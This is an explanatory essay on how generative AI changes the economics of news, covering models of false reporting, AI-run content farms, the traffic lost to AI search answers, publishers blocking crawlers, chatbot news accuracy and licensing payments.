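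Cheng and colleagues largely avoided the problem by training the model on a weighted combination of engagement and low polarization. Suppose one version of an article scores 8 for engagement and 6 for polarization, and another scores 7 and 3. The first version scores higher if only engagement counts, but with weights of 70% and 30%, the second scores higher, at 4.0 (0.7 × 7 − 0.3 × 3) to 3.8 (0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 6). The trained model made articles more engaging without making them much more polarizing, mainly by adjusting features such as provocative language that affect polarization a lot and engagement only a little.

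Models and human raters gave the scores, not people deciding what to read, so the effect on clicks is uncertain. Polarization isn't the same as inaccuracy, and Cheng and colleagues checked that invented facts didn't explain their results. The experiment shows that an outlet can limit the political side effects while losing only a little engagement. An outlet that earns money only from engagement has no financial reason to accept even that loss.

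### What readers pay for

Clicks can be a poor guide to what readers value. Capozza and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Martin, Vasserman and Pfiffer, who used near-random differences in when readers met a paywall to identify which articles led them to subscribe. Readers were very willing to pay for "hard" news, such as local politics and public health. Engagement data severely underestimated demand for investigative journalism.

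An editor who ranks stories by views may drop stories that earn more money. Suppose a view earns one cent and a new subscriber is worth $60. A celebrity story that gets 50,000 views and no new subscribers would earn $500. An investigation of the town's water supply that gets 4,000 views and ten new subscribers would earn $640.

Subscription income therefore gives an outlet a better reason to pay for reporting than advertising does. It is still an imperfect measure of value, since automatic billing and awkward cancellation keep some people subscribed to things they no longer want. Readers who are willing to pay for investigations also might not notice if one were wrong. But their willingness to pay suggests that outlets could do better by competing on reporting than by trying to publish as much as cheap sites do.

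Outlets also depend on feeds and aggregators for readers. Capozza and colleagues cite an estimate by Simonov and co-authors that a day among the top five items on Yandex News, Russia's largest aggregator, brought an outlet nearly 380,000 extra visitors. After a law made aggregators less likely to feature independent outlets, those outlets wrote longer articles with longer headlines, which suggests they had been writing to suit the ranking.

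### Copying original reporting

Copying was common long before generative AI, as the low share of original reporting in French online news showed. AI makes copying faster and cheaper, which has two effects on the outlet that paid for the original report.

Speed matters because the outlet has the story to itself only until the copies appear. Suppose an investigation costs $10,000, and 400,000 people read about it over the following 24 hours, arriving at a steady rate and each worth five cents. Once copies appear, 40% of new readers still choose the original. The outlet's income depends on its head start:

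| Head start over copies | Share of readers who use the original | Income |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 55% | $11,000 |
| 4 hours | 50% | $10,000 |
| 30 minutes | 41% | $8,250 |

With only half an hour's lead, the investigation loses money, and an outlet that expected this wouldn't begin it. But if half of later readers chose the original, the investigation would cover its costs even with no head start. In an earlier version of their paper, Pant and Trombetta (2022) cite Cagé and co-authors on the commercial value of a reputation for original content. This value grows as the head start shrinks.

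Cheap rewriting also increases the number of copies. A rewrite that costs $100 in staff time needs 2,000 readers at five cents each to break even. At $1 it needs 20. Local reports that were once too minor to copy then become worth copying, which could reduce the benefit of specialising in news that rivals don't carry. Copies may also send some readers to the original, as aggregators sometimes do, which would offset part of the original outlet's loss. Chatbots that answer readers directly may send fewer.

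Copying also undermines the reward for waiting in Pant and Trombetta's model, where publishing second proves that an outlet did research, because a site that rewrites its rival's story also publishes second. Suppose three outlets copy for every one that waits to do research, and copiers are as likely as any outlet to be capable of research. If readers can't tell the two groups apart, publishing second raises an outlet's reputation to about 63% instead of 100%. Research on the $4,000 scoop is then worth about $1,600 in reputation, while waiting costs $2,000, so even a capable outlet publishes at once. It could set itself apart by publishing the documents or recordings behind its story, but copiers could then use those too.

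## The relative cost of true and false reporting

Unlike a site that rewrites a rival's stories, a site that invents its stories doesn't depend on anyone having done the reporting. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet modeled when inventing news is more profitable than reporting it, and how AI could change that.

In the model, many small producers publish items that are either true or false. Readers don't pay, so producers earn advertising income in proportion to the time readers spend on their items. A share ω (omega) of readers are informed, meaning they recognise every false item without effort and ignore it. Uninformed readers can't tell true items from false and read both. A false item costs a fraction θ (theta) of what a true one costs, because nobody has to find anything out. The paper's term for false items is "lies", but the results don't depend on whether the writer knows that an item is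 false.

### When falsehood pays

Suppose 60% of readers are informed and everything on the market is true. A producer that adds a false item will attract only the 40% who are uninformed, so the item earns 40% of what a true one would. The producer gains by publishing it only if it costs less than 40% as much to produce as a true one. If θ is the cost of a false item divided by the cost of a true one, false reporting is more profitable than true reporting at θ = 0.25 but less profitable at θ = 0.5.

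If both groups value information equally, the market is entirely truthful when

[ω/(1 − ω)] × [θ/(1 − θ)] > 1.

This simplifies to ω + θ > 1. With ω at 0.6, the tipping point is therefore θ = 0.4.

Below the tipping point, some producers still report the truth. As true items become scarce, informed readers spend longer on each one that remains, which raises its income. The market settles where true and false items earn the same return on their cost, and the share of false items is then

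P = 1 − {[ω/(1 − ω)] × [θ/(1 − θ)]}^(1/(1 − σ)).

σ (sigma), a number between 0 and 1, measures how much total reading time grows when producers publish more. If σ is 0.5, publishing four times as many items only doubles total reading time, so each item gets half as much as before.

With ω = 0.6, θ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, the term in curly brackets is 1.5 × 1/3 = 0.5 and the exponent is 2, so P = 1 − 0.25 = 75%. When a quarter of items are true, informed readers spend twice as long on each true item as they would if everything were true. A true item then earns 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 = 1.6, while a false one earns 0.4. The true item both earns and costs four times as much, so revenue per unit of cost is the same for both.

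The share of false items rises quickly once θ falls below the tipping point (σ is 0.5 throughout):

| Cost of a false item relative to a true one (θ) | Share of false items if 60% of readers are informed | Share of false items if 80% are informed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 59% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 97% | 80% |

Raising the informed share from 60% to 80% restores a truthful market at θ = 0.25, but not at θ = 0.1.

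The tipping point doesn't depend on σ, but the share of false items past that point does. In the example with 75% false items, the share would be 58% if σ were 0.2 and 97% if σ were 0.8. When σ is high, readers give each true item only a little more time as true items become scarcer, so true items have to become very scarce before they earn back their cost.

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet are fairly confident that AI lowers θ. They are less sure about ω, because producers can use AI to make falsehoods more convincing, while readers can use it to detect them. They call this race a "drone war" and presume the producers are winning. In Ethosfera's *Joseph Stiglitz on AI and the economics of truth*, an interview with both economists, Stiglitz said that society is now in the mixed state, with "lots of good information, but also a lot of garbage". Ventura-Bolet worried that society was heading towards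 a state with only lies.

Nobody has measured ω directly, and the available figures lead to very different estimates. In Angelucci and Prat's surveys, 47% of people confidently picked the true version of a major political story. If those are the informed readers, the market is truthful only while θ stays above 0.53. Angelucci and Prat also estimated that 82% would pick the true version if they had to choose, which would lower the threshold to 0.18. That threshold is probably too optimistic, because some of the 82% would be guessing.

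### Visits that go to intermediaries

The model also includes AI intermediaries, such as chatbots and search summaries, that use outlets' reporting to answer readers. Readers spend a share λ of their time with intermediaries, and producers earn income only from the remaining 1 − λ. A higher λ reduces the income from true and false items in the same proportion, so producers make less of both, but P, the share of false items, doesn't change.

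The effect builds up over time because news goes out of date. The model treats true information as a stock that loses part of its value each year and that new reporting refills. Reporters also draw on the stock. For example, an article on this year's school budget takes less work if someone covered last year's. If the stock falls far enough, new reporting costs more than it can earn and production stops, which Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet call information collapse. A temporary shock that pushes the stock too low can therefore do permanent damage.

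With the parameter values used in the charts, raising λ from 0.2 to 0.4 would reduce the long-run stock of true information by about a fifth, and raising it slightly above 0.5 would eventually reduce the stock to zero. These values only illustrate the shape of the curves and are not evidence that real news markets would collapse at that point.

Better access to useful facts can also shrink the total stock of them. Suppose readers can easily draw on 30 facts from a stock of 100. An AI system that raises the share to 42% at first gives them 42 facts. But if news spreads faster, being the first to know something is worth less, and producers may invest less in finding things out. If the stock then shrinks to 60, readers can draw on about 25 facts, fewer than they started with. Readers could also end up better off, because the same technology makes reporting cheaper, and the model doesn't determine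 which effect is larger.

Stiglitz told Fortune (2026) that the paper extends his 1980 work with Sanford Grossman on financial markets. They argued that if prices already reflected all available information, nobody would have a reason to pay to collect it. A chatbot that passed on every outlet's findings perfectly would have a similar effect on reporting.

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet suggest that a single dominant AI company would have some reason to leave news outlets enough visits to survive, because it would need their reporting in later years. Competing AI companies might each take as many visits as they could, since none of them would bear the full loss if reporting declined. They did not model this effect, which would be an exception to the usual view that more competition is better for the public.

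### What the model leaves out

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model assumes that readers pay nothing. They acknowledge that it leaves out subscriptions, which provide most of the New York Times's income. They also assume that what a producer publishes today doesn't affect its later profits, so an outlet caught inventing a story loses nothing. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's reputation model, by contrast, an outlet caught in an error loses its whole reputation. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet write that reputation might be an important extension of their model. Campante, Durante and colleagues found in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* that concern about AI fakes raised visits to a trusted German newspaper.

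Some other simplifications make the model more optimistic. In its main version, the existing stock of falsehoods doesn't make true reporting more expensive, although in practice reporters spend time debunking rumours. Uninformed readers in this version also eventually recognise old falsehoods, though not new ones. A false medical claim that people still believed ten years later would do more harm than this version allows for.

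In *Discussion of "The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem"*, the economist Wei Li (2025) objected that without realistic numbers, readers can't tell how large the effects are or which matter most. Li thought even rough values for λ, ω and θ would help show whether feasible policies could restore a truthful market. Li also asked for a threshold between intermediaries that mostly take readers from outlets and those that bring outlets new readers.

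Li proposed three changes to how the model handles falsehood. The first would replace the division into true and false with a continuous scale of quality, with readers less likely to detect better-made items. This would suit newsrooms, where a typical failure is a mostly accurate article with an invented quotation or a wrong date. Readers may miss such an error more easily than a wholly invented event because the rest of the article is mostly correct.

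Li would also make ω depend on how much effort readers put into checking items. Suppose a false item does its reader 50 cents' worth of harm, and the cost of checking an item varies evenly across the public from nothing to 50 cents. If one item in ten is false, a check saves 5 cents on average, so only the 10% of readers who can check for less than that will do it. If every item were true, nobody would check, and any false item that cost less to produce than a true one would be profitable, so the market can't stay free of false items. With θ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, it settles at about 64% false items.

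If AI tools halved everyone's checking costs, the share of false items in this example would fall to about 35%. Reliable tools for readers could therefore do a lot of good even if AI also made falsehoods cheaper to produce. Li points out that AI could make verification cheaper but, because of its errors, less dependable.

The third change would let producers choose whom to reach. If 80% of the public is informed but a producer can target a group in which only 50% are, the tipping point for that group is θ = 0.5 instead of 0.2. A market could then look accurate on average while one group of readers received mostly false items.

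Li proposes different policies for validated outlets and other channels. Validated outlets would get help proving where their reports came from, and would receive credit and a share of the income when intermediaries use their work. Other channels would face a higher expected cost of deception through legal liability, which raises θ, and through limits on how far unverifiable claims can spread. The proposal depends on someone deciding which outlets to validate, and on those outlets not changing after approval.

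### Newsrooms and content farms

The model has a single θ for the whole market, but AI may change the cost of falsehood by different amounts for different producers. Suppose an original report costs $500 to research, $200 to draft and $60 to check, while an invented story costs only the $200 for drafting. If AI cuts drafting to $2, an invented story costs an anonymous site $2, because the site loses nothing if readers find out. A newspaper loses $2,000 if readers find out, which happens one time in five, so its expected cost is $402.

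| | True report | Invented story | θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous site, before AI | $760 | $200 | 0.26 |
| Anonymous site, with AI | $562 | $2 | 0.004 |
| Newspaper, before AI | $760 | $600 | 0.79 |
| Newspaper, with AI | $562 | $402 | 0.72 |

AI barely changes θ for the newspaper, because nearly all the cost of a falsehood is the risk to its reputation. About 60% of its readers are informed, which is still well above the tipping point of 0.4. The anonymous site was already below the tipping point, and AI reduces the cost of its falsehoods to almost nothing.

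If a newspaper had little reputation to lose, so that an exposed falsehood cost it only $600, its θ would fall from 0.42 to 0.22 and cross the tipping point. AI may therefore do the most harm to accuracy at outlets that are weak but not yet disreputable, such as a local paper whose readers have no alternative or a title whose owner plans to close it. Even then, few newsrooms would deliberately invent a story, because conscience and law also hold them back. They are more likely to publish unchecked drafts, which count as true or false in the model only after the fact.

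Content farms are sites that publish large numbers of cheap articles to attract advertising. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, counts those that rely on AI. It includes a site only if there is clear evidence that AI writes a substantial part of the content, there is strong evidence that people don't oversee it properly, the site's design could lead readers to think journalists wrote it, and the site doesn't clearly disclose its use of AI (Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2026, *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*). This excludes outlets that supervise their AI effectively. Jean-Marc Manach, a journalist at the French news site Next, keeps a separate list of sites that AI writes wholly or partly, most of them in French.

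| Date | NewsGuard's count | Manach's count |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 49 | |
| May 2024 | | about 75 |
| February 2025 | | 1,000 |
| July 2025 | | more than 4,000 |
| December 2025 | | 8,900 |
| March 2026 | 3,006 | |
| July 2026 | 3,749 | about 15,000 |

The NewsGuard figure for 2023 comes from *The rise of AI-generated news websites*, by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Manach's figures come from Waugh's *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms* (2025), Krug and Manach's presentation *Mesurer l'impact des Sites Gen IA* (2025), and Jordaan's *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (2026). Jordaan's article also gives NewsGuard's latest count.

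Both lists have grown partly because people have looked harder. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem, since it launched a data feed in March 2026 that warns platforms and advertisers about such sites (NewsGuard, 2026). Still, Manach's list for French alone is about four times as long as NewsGuard's for 16 languages, so NewsGuard's probably misses many sites, even allowing for its stricter definition.

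Neither list counts falsehoods. Many of the sites rewrite or translate real articles, and these versions may be accurate. Manach and his students examined the first 75 or so sites and found that at least a quarter consisted of plagiarised news. Others make serious false claims. Manach told Jordaan about one operator whose AI-written articles falsely accused supermarkets of selling carcinogenic meat.

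### How much attention the farms get

The audience company Médiamétrie measured visits to AI-run sites in France using a panel of 20,000 people whose browsing it records automatically. It tracked sites from Manach's list that had been among the 1,000 sites Google's Discover feed recommended most. Krug and Manach reported that these sites had 15.7 million visitors in October 2025, about a quarter of the population. Geste (2026), an association of French online publishers, reported 23 million visitors in April 2026, nearly 40% of the population. The April measurement also covered sites recommended by Microsoft's MSN portal, which may explain part of the increase.

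Time spent gives a very different picture. The figures for an average day in October 2025 were:

| | News sites | AI-run sites |
|---|---|---|
| Daily visitors | 17.3 million | 1.7 million |
| Time per visitor | 11 min 14 s | 1 min 15 s |
| Pages per visitor | 10 | 3 |

AI-run sites get only about 1% as much reading time as news sites, calculated by multiplying visitors by time spent. In the model, uninformed readers divide their time in proportion to what producers publish, so large numbers of cheap items should capture most of it. French readers don't behave that way. They may notice poor articles and leave quickly, or they may keep habits that the model leaves out. Either would help explain why false news hasn't taken over the market even though it costs almost nothing to produce.

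On a given day, 84% of visitors to AI-run sites also visited a news site, compared with 36% of internet users generally, so most of these readers have another source that could correct a false claim. People aged 65 and over made up 43% of daily visitors to the AI-run sites and 35% of daily visitors to news sites, possibly because they use the Discover feed more. Their larger share doesn't show that the AI-run sites reach uninformed people, because older adults in the US studies mentioned earlier were better at telling true news from false.

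A site can still make money with a small audience. More than three quarters of the French sites belong to fewer than 300 operators, most of them one-person or very small businesses, and about 100 of these run networks of more than 20 sites. Manach told Jordaan that two operators earned over $2 million in three months from a single English-language site. Manach said readers stayed on a deceptive article to examine it and write complaints, and Google's algorithm treated the extra time as a sign of interest. Waugh reported that some operators also earn money from "backlinking", which usually means selling links that help other sites rank higher in search results. That income hardly depends on human readers, so informed readers can't reduce it by staying away.

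Targeting advertising could work better. Automated systems place adverts on these sites regardless of quality, so well-known brands fund them unintentionally. The French Sénat's *Les zones grises de l'information* (2026) recommends that advertising sellers disclose where adverts appear and let advertisers exclude disinformation sites. If these measures halved the income from each false item, a false item would earn 20% of what a true one does in the example with 60% informed readers, and the tipping point would fall from θ = 0.4 to θ = 0.2. That would protect outlets near the old tipping point but do little about a site whose θ is 0.004.

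The division between newsrooms and farms is also becoming less clear. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) describes Brown Brothers Media, a company that bought formerly reputable titles, including Silicon Canals and Space Daily. The investigation, for the technology site Futurism, found plagiarism, invented material and fake authors with false credentials. Most of the traffic seemed to come from Google, and the company's articles often filled the top places in Google News's personalised feed. The company stopped publishing after the investigation, at least for a time.

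A buyer in this position can use up an old newspaper's reputation instead of maintaining it. The θ of an established newspaper protects accuracy only if the owner expects to need its good name later. A scheme like Li's that validated outlets by their past record would also have to track changes in their ownership. Exposure did work here, but it depended on reporters at another outlet and came only after the articles had reached a large audience.

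Established media companies have also adopted some of the farms' methods. Manach described one journalist who published 500 articles in a day, including several versions of the same stories to improve the odds that a feed would recommend one. He also found that half the named journalists on some of a large French media group's sites didn't exist. These are one investigator's findings and don't show how common such practices are, but they suggest that the lower cost of careless work tempts some newsrooms as well as anonymous sites.

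### Early and mature AI

*Generative AI and deceptive news consumption* (Sandrini and Somogyi, 2023) models a typical reader who divides time between real news and deceptive articles, such as clickbait and fake news. The reader can get real news directly from outlets or through an AI portal. In the model, early improvements in AI lead the reader to waste more time on deceptive articles, which harms readers and news outlets and benefits deceptive sites. News outlets also invest less in reporting, which makes the harm worse. Once AI passes a certain level of quality, further improvements benefit readers, but news outlets still don't gain.

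Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet describe nearly the opposite sequence, in which a better AI system helps readers at first and harms them later, as the stock of true information shrinks. The two results are compatible because Sandrini and Somogyi compare better and worse AI systems, while Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet follow the effects of one improvement over time. A good chatbot could therefore give readers better answers this year and have less reporting to draw on in ten years.

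News outlets end up worse off in both models, and neither can be used to tell how close current systems are to the point where the effects change. AI systems have become far more capable since 2023, so the early stage that Sandrini and Somogyi describe may already be over. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet think AI's mistakes limit the damage to outlets, because people who can't fully trust a chatbot's answer still have a reason to open the original article. That reason weakens as AI becomes more accurate.

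## Chatbots and AI summaries between outlets and readers

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model takes the share of reading time that goes to AI intermediaries, λ, as given. In practice, that share depends on how often readers accept an AI answer instead of visiting an outlet, and on how outlets and AI companies respond.

### How an answer replaces a visit

Suppose a reader wants to know why a town has closed its bridge. An ordinary search engine lists pages, and the reader opens the local newspaper's article, sees its adverts and may one day subscribe. An AI intermediary instead finds the article, perhaps with others, and uses a language model to write a short answer with links. A reader satisfied with the answer has no reason to open the article, so the newspaper earns nothing from that reader, even though its reporter found out why the bridge was closed.

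Google's AI Overviews are answers of this kind on its search pages. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, measured their effect with a randomised experiment. For two weeks in early 2026, 1,065 people in the US used Google with a browser extension that recorded their clicks. The extension changed nothing for one group. For a second group, it removed every overview and moved the ordinary results up to fill the space, which participants generally didn't notice. A third group had to use AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. These people clicked through to websites even less, but that result is tentative because many of them dropped out or found ways around the extension.

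Overviews appeared on about 42% of searches. On those searches, people clicked ordinary results 0.38 times per search when they saw the overview and 0.61 times when the extension had removed it. In a later ProMarket article, Agarwal and Sen put the drop at 39.8% and reported that overviews increased searches without any click by 34.5%. If searches with and without overviews would otherwise get the same number of clicks on average, overviews reduce clicks on ordinary results across all searches by about 17%.

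Google has said that the visits websites still get from searches with overviews are of higher quality, but in the experiment people with and without overviews stayed on websites equally long and left immediately equally often. People who lost the overviews also found searching as easy as before and rated the results as highly. The participants used desktop computers and visited all kinds of websites, so the loss of visits for news sites could be larger or smaller.

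Links inside the answers make up little of the difference. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that a representative panel of 900 Americans clicked a cited source in about 1% of their visits to overviews. Chatbots also refer few readers. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) cites a study by Shi and co-authors in which 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to another site, compared with 31.1% of Google searches.

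According to the Reuters Institute's *The information ecosystem is being redrawn by AI*, Google search traffic to publishers fell by a third worldwide in the year to November 2025, and news executives expected a further 43% fall. AI answers are probably not the only cause, since Google also changes how it ranks pages.

### Why fewer visits can mean less checking

Suppose a local newspaper's website gets a million visits a month, 400,000 of them from Google. Each visit earns one cent from advertising, and one in 4,000 leads to a subscription worth $60, so the average visit is worth 2.5 cents. If visits from Google fall by a third, the newspaper loses about $3,300 a month, or 13% of the site's income. That money would have paid for about 110 accuracy checks at $30 each.

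Lost visits also weaken the incentive to check. An exposed error costs an outlet future income, so an outlet with less income to lose has less reason to avoid errors. Suppose again that an outlet expects to lose $40 by skipping a $30 check. If its income fell by a third and the cost of an exposed error fell in proportion, the expected loss would be about $27, and the outlet would save money by not checking. At the local newspaper, which lost only 13%, the expected loss would be about $35, so checking would still save money.

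Newsrooms have responded differently to past losses of revenue. In the studies that Capozza and colleagues describe, American newspapers covered less local politics after Craigslist spread, but Norwegian ones published more serious news after broadband arrived. One possible reason is that Craigslist took advertising without offering readers any news, whereas broadband gave Norwegian readers plenty of free tabloid material, so local papers' own reporting became the reason to buy them.

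AI answers are more like broadband in this respect, because they cover widely reported facts well but contain nothing about a town that nobody reports on. This gives outlets a reason to specialise in original reporting. But an AI intermediary can summarise an exclusive story once it is online, so specialising may protect outlets less than it did in Norway.

### Outlets that block AI crawlers

AI companies collect web pages with programs called crawlers. A website's owner can ask the companies to keep crawlers off the site by listing them in a public file called robots.txt, and the major AI companies have promised to respect these requests. Some crawlers collect text for training models and others fetch pages to answer users' questions, so an outlet can refuse one use and allow the other.

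Zhao and Berman (2026), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, followed 30 newspaper websites from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 until Google introduced AI Overviews in May 2024. About three quarters of them blocked AI crawlers at some point. Within six weeks of starting to block, sites lost about 7% of their visits relative to sites that had not blocked crawlers by then. A panel that records only human browsing gave a similar but less precise estimate, so the decline was probably not just a loss of crawler visits.

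Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mentioned the blocking newspapers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them. A fall this fast is surprising, though, because few readers came from chatbots at the time and a new block doesn't remove what a model has already learned. The estimated fall is also statistically indistinguishable from zero after about 20 weeks, and close to zero for sites outside the top 100. This is weak evidence that blocking does lasting harm, but it gives outlets little reason to expect blocking to bring readers back.

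The newspapers didn't respond by publishing more text, but their pages gained 68% more interactive elements and 50% more advertising and targeting technology compared with retail websites. The interactive elements may be harder for a chatbot to replace, and the advertising technology helps a site earn more from each remaining visit. Newspapers can add both without making their reporting more accurate. Editorial jobs made up a growing share of new job postings, which is some evidence that newspapers weren't rushing to replace journalists. But a newsroom can advertise jobs while losing staff, and the data end before the largest falls in search traffic.

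News outlets that block AI platforms tend to be more reliable. Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026), in *LLMs as Gatekeepers*, combined the blocking records of 8,082 news and media sites with factual-reporting ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. For each of five AI platforms, between 85% and 97% of the sites that blocked it had a high or very high rating, compared with 54.5% of all sites. By the end of 2025, the size-weighted average rating of the sites still open to ChatGPT and Perplexity had fallen, while the average for Google's Gemini had barely changed.

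Readers who click through have so far seen little of this decline. On a scale from 0 to 10 where lower is better, the sites that AI platforms sent people to in 2025 averaged between 1.68 and 2.18, compared with 2.50 for ordinary search. One reason is that AI platforms send 10–16% of their visits to academic journals, versus 1.7% for ordinary search. When an outlet blocked Perplexity, its visits from there fell by almost half, and most of the lost visits went to other large outlets that hadn't blocked it. But these figures cover only the links people open. Most readers of AI answers don't open any, and the answers they read may rest on weaker sources than the sites people visit.

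### Why outlets stay in Google's overviews

Until 2026, a site could keep its pages out of Google's AI overviews only by leaving Google Search or by giving up the short description under its search result. Either choice reduced its visits. After an order from the UK's competition authority, Google introduced a setting that removes a site from overviews without affecting its search ranking, and opened it to all websites on 31 August 2026.

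Almost no site owners seem to have used the setting to withdraw from overviews. Liu studied about 22,000 sites that already blocked AI crawlers, roughly half of them publishers or news sites. A week after the change, more than 99.5% of the blocking sites with full records still appeared as sources in overviews. Through mid-November, Liu found no increase in sites that ranked well in search but never appeared in overviews. Only a site's owner can see the setting, so the study infers withdrawals from this pattern. The eleven-week period is also short, and nearly two thirds of the sites that blocked Google's training crawler had used a one-click option from the internet company Cloudflare, so their owners may not have thought much about overviews.

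An example based on Agarwal and Sen's proportions shows why each outlet might stay in Google's overviews even though all of them would gain by leaving together. Suppose 100 searches on a topic would bring an outlet 61 visits without an overview. With one, they bring 38 visits from the ordinary results and three from links in the overview. If the outlet withdraws and Google writes the overview from rivals' pages, the outlet loses the three visits and recovers none of the other 20. If every outlet that covers the topic withdrew, Google would have no reporting to summarise, and they might all get their visits back.

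### What happens to reporting over time

Chan (2026), in *AI and the Collapse of the www*, models an AI platform that gives too little weight to how today's visits to publishers fund tomorrow's content. The platform benefits immediately from keeping readers on its own pages, while much of the harm comes later and falls on others. It therefore leaves publishers too few visits, and information that is expensive to produce can become "subcritical", meaning that it no longer earns enough to fund its replacement.

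As an illustration, with figures that are not Chan's, suppose outlets spend all their income from visits on new reporting and each dollar spent earns $1.10, so reporting grows. If AI answers take a fifth of the visits, each dollar earns 88 cents, and after five rounds outlets can afford about 53 cents of reporting for every dollar they began with. Chan shows that this kind of decline can happen even if all content is truthful, AI answers are accurate and readers are rational.

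Search engines also use visits to judge which sources are good, so when fewer people click, ordinary search gets worse and people rely more on AI answers. This could hurt new but careful outlets most, because they depend on search to reach readers who don't yet know them. Chan proposes remedies including royalties that replace lost visits, audited records of where information came from, and payments for topics of special importance.

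The decline may be faster if the best outlets leave first. In the model in *When Search Eats the Web* (2026), high-quality publishers have other ways to earn money, so they close their sites to AI crawlers and the remaining sources get worse. This fits the pattern Zhou and colleagues found, though Liu's results suggest that few outlets will leave if leaving removes them from Google's answers.

AI answers may also change what outlets choose to report. In the model of Liu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization*, each producer has limited space to divide between information that everyone values and information that matters mainly to its own audience. In coverage of a city budget, for example, the size of the tax rise matters to everyone, while the cut to cycle lanes matters mainly to cyclists. The effect of AI depends on how reliable it is:

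- If AI is unreliable, it changes nothing.
- At a middling level of reliability, no reader leaves, but producers have to lower their prices to keep them.
- Once AI is reliable enough, the readers who fit each producer least well switch to it, and the producer shifts toward information for the readers who remain.

An example with invented numbers shows the last step. Suppose a cycling news site has 1,000 cyclists and 1,000 general readers. An extra hour on general facts makes the site worth $1 a year more to every reader, or $2,000 in total. An extra hour on cycle lanes makes it worth $1.50 a year more to each cyclist, or $1,500 in total. If the general readers all move to a chatbot, the hour on general facts is worth only $1,000, so the site spends the hour on cycle lanes instead.

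Liu and Zhu call this polarization, though it is closer to slant by selection, since nothing the site publishes is false. The effect is weaker when more producers compete. In an extension of the model, AI learns from what producers publish, so they have another reason to hold back generally useful facts, which would improve the AI they compete with. The middle stage also matters for subscription outlets, whose income could fall before they lose any readers.

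### How accurately chatbots report the news

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested how accurately six chatbots with web search answered questions about the day's news. Over two weeks in February 2026, they generated a total of 2,100 multiple-choice questions from each day's BBC News articles in six languages. Four chatbots answered more than 90% correctly, led by Gemini 3 Flash at 95.6%. GPT-5 scored 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%.

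These scores are impressive for events only hours old, but the conditions were favourable. The BBC is easy to find online, and a multiple-choice question includes the right answer among its options. When the researchers removed the options from one day's questions, accuracy fell by 16–17% on average. People also ask questions that contain mistakes, for example by misremembering which minister resigned. When Suzgun and colleagues added subtle false details to questions, chatbots that had scored 88–96% fell to between 19% and 70%. The most easily misled chatbot accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

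More than 70% of the errors came from failing to find the right source, and chatbots that found it almost always gave the right answer. Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79%, and the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet when they answered Hindi questions. If the main problem is reaching the right article, answers could get worse when reliable outlets block chatbots, even as the models improve.

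A chatbot's errors can also make it harder for readers to tell which of the outlets it cites are careful. Suppose a careful outlet makes an error in 2% of its articles and a careless one in 7%, and a chatbot adds an error to 10% of its summaries. People who read the articles themselves find 3.5 times as many errors in the careless outlet's work. People who read only the summaries find errors in about 12% of those based on the careful outlet and 16% of those based on the careless one, only 1.4 times as many. If they blame the outlets, the careful one gets blamed for mistakes it didn't make, and if they blame the chatbot, the careless one avoids much of the blame for its own. Either way, the careful outlet gains less from checking its work than it would if people read its articles.

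### Paying outlets for AI answers

Payments from technology companies could replace some of the income outlets lose when fewer readers visit their sites. These companies have paid for news before, often under the threat of regulation. Brown and Jaźwińska (2025), in *Journalism Zero*, write that in 2020 Google promised publishers $1 billion over three years, and in 2021 Facebook promised journalism the same. Facebook began withdrawing a year later.

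Some governments have tried to make payment compulsory through bargaining codes, laws that push platforms to negotiate with news outlets. Facebook briefly blocked news in Australia in 2021 to protest a proposed code. In 2023 its parent company, Meta, blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada after parliament passed a similar law. Meta could do this because, as it said at the time, people didn't come to Facebook for news. AI companies would find it harder to do without news, because their chatbots need current reporting to answer questions about current events. In Suzgun and colleagues' test, accuracy fell by 31–46% when the chatbots couldn't search the web.

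A licence lets an AI company use an outlet's work for a fee. By May 2025, several dozen publishers had licences with OpenAI or shared revenue with Perplexity, but most news organisations had no such deal. Agarwal and Sen warn that licences may favour large publishers, which can negotiate better terms, and that a fee doesn't replace the chance to turn visitors into subscribers. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* argues that outlets should seek payment for the whole value that news adds to AI systems, not only for lost referrals. A fixed fee gives an outlet money it could spend on fact-checking but little reason to do so, unless the AI company would refuse to renew a careless outlet's licence.

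Usage marketplaces tie payment more closely to what an outlet publishes. Cloudflare and Amazon run systems that let publishers charge AI crawlers for access. In February 2026, Microsoft announced a marketplace that pays publishers according to how AI systems use their work, with the Associated Press among the first partners.

In *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026), Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues, several of whom work at Microsoft, propose a way to calculate payments to publishers for material used in AI answers. Software splits every article into single facts and comments, groups identical ones from different publishers, and records who published each one and when. When an AI answer uses a fact, the payment goes to publishers that carried it. The paper compares three rules for dividing the money: sharing it equally, giving all of it to the first publisher, and rewarding publishers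 whose contribution is hard to replace.

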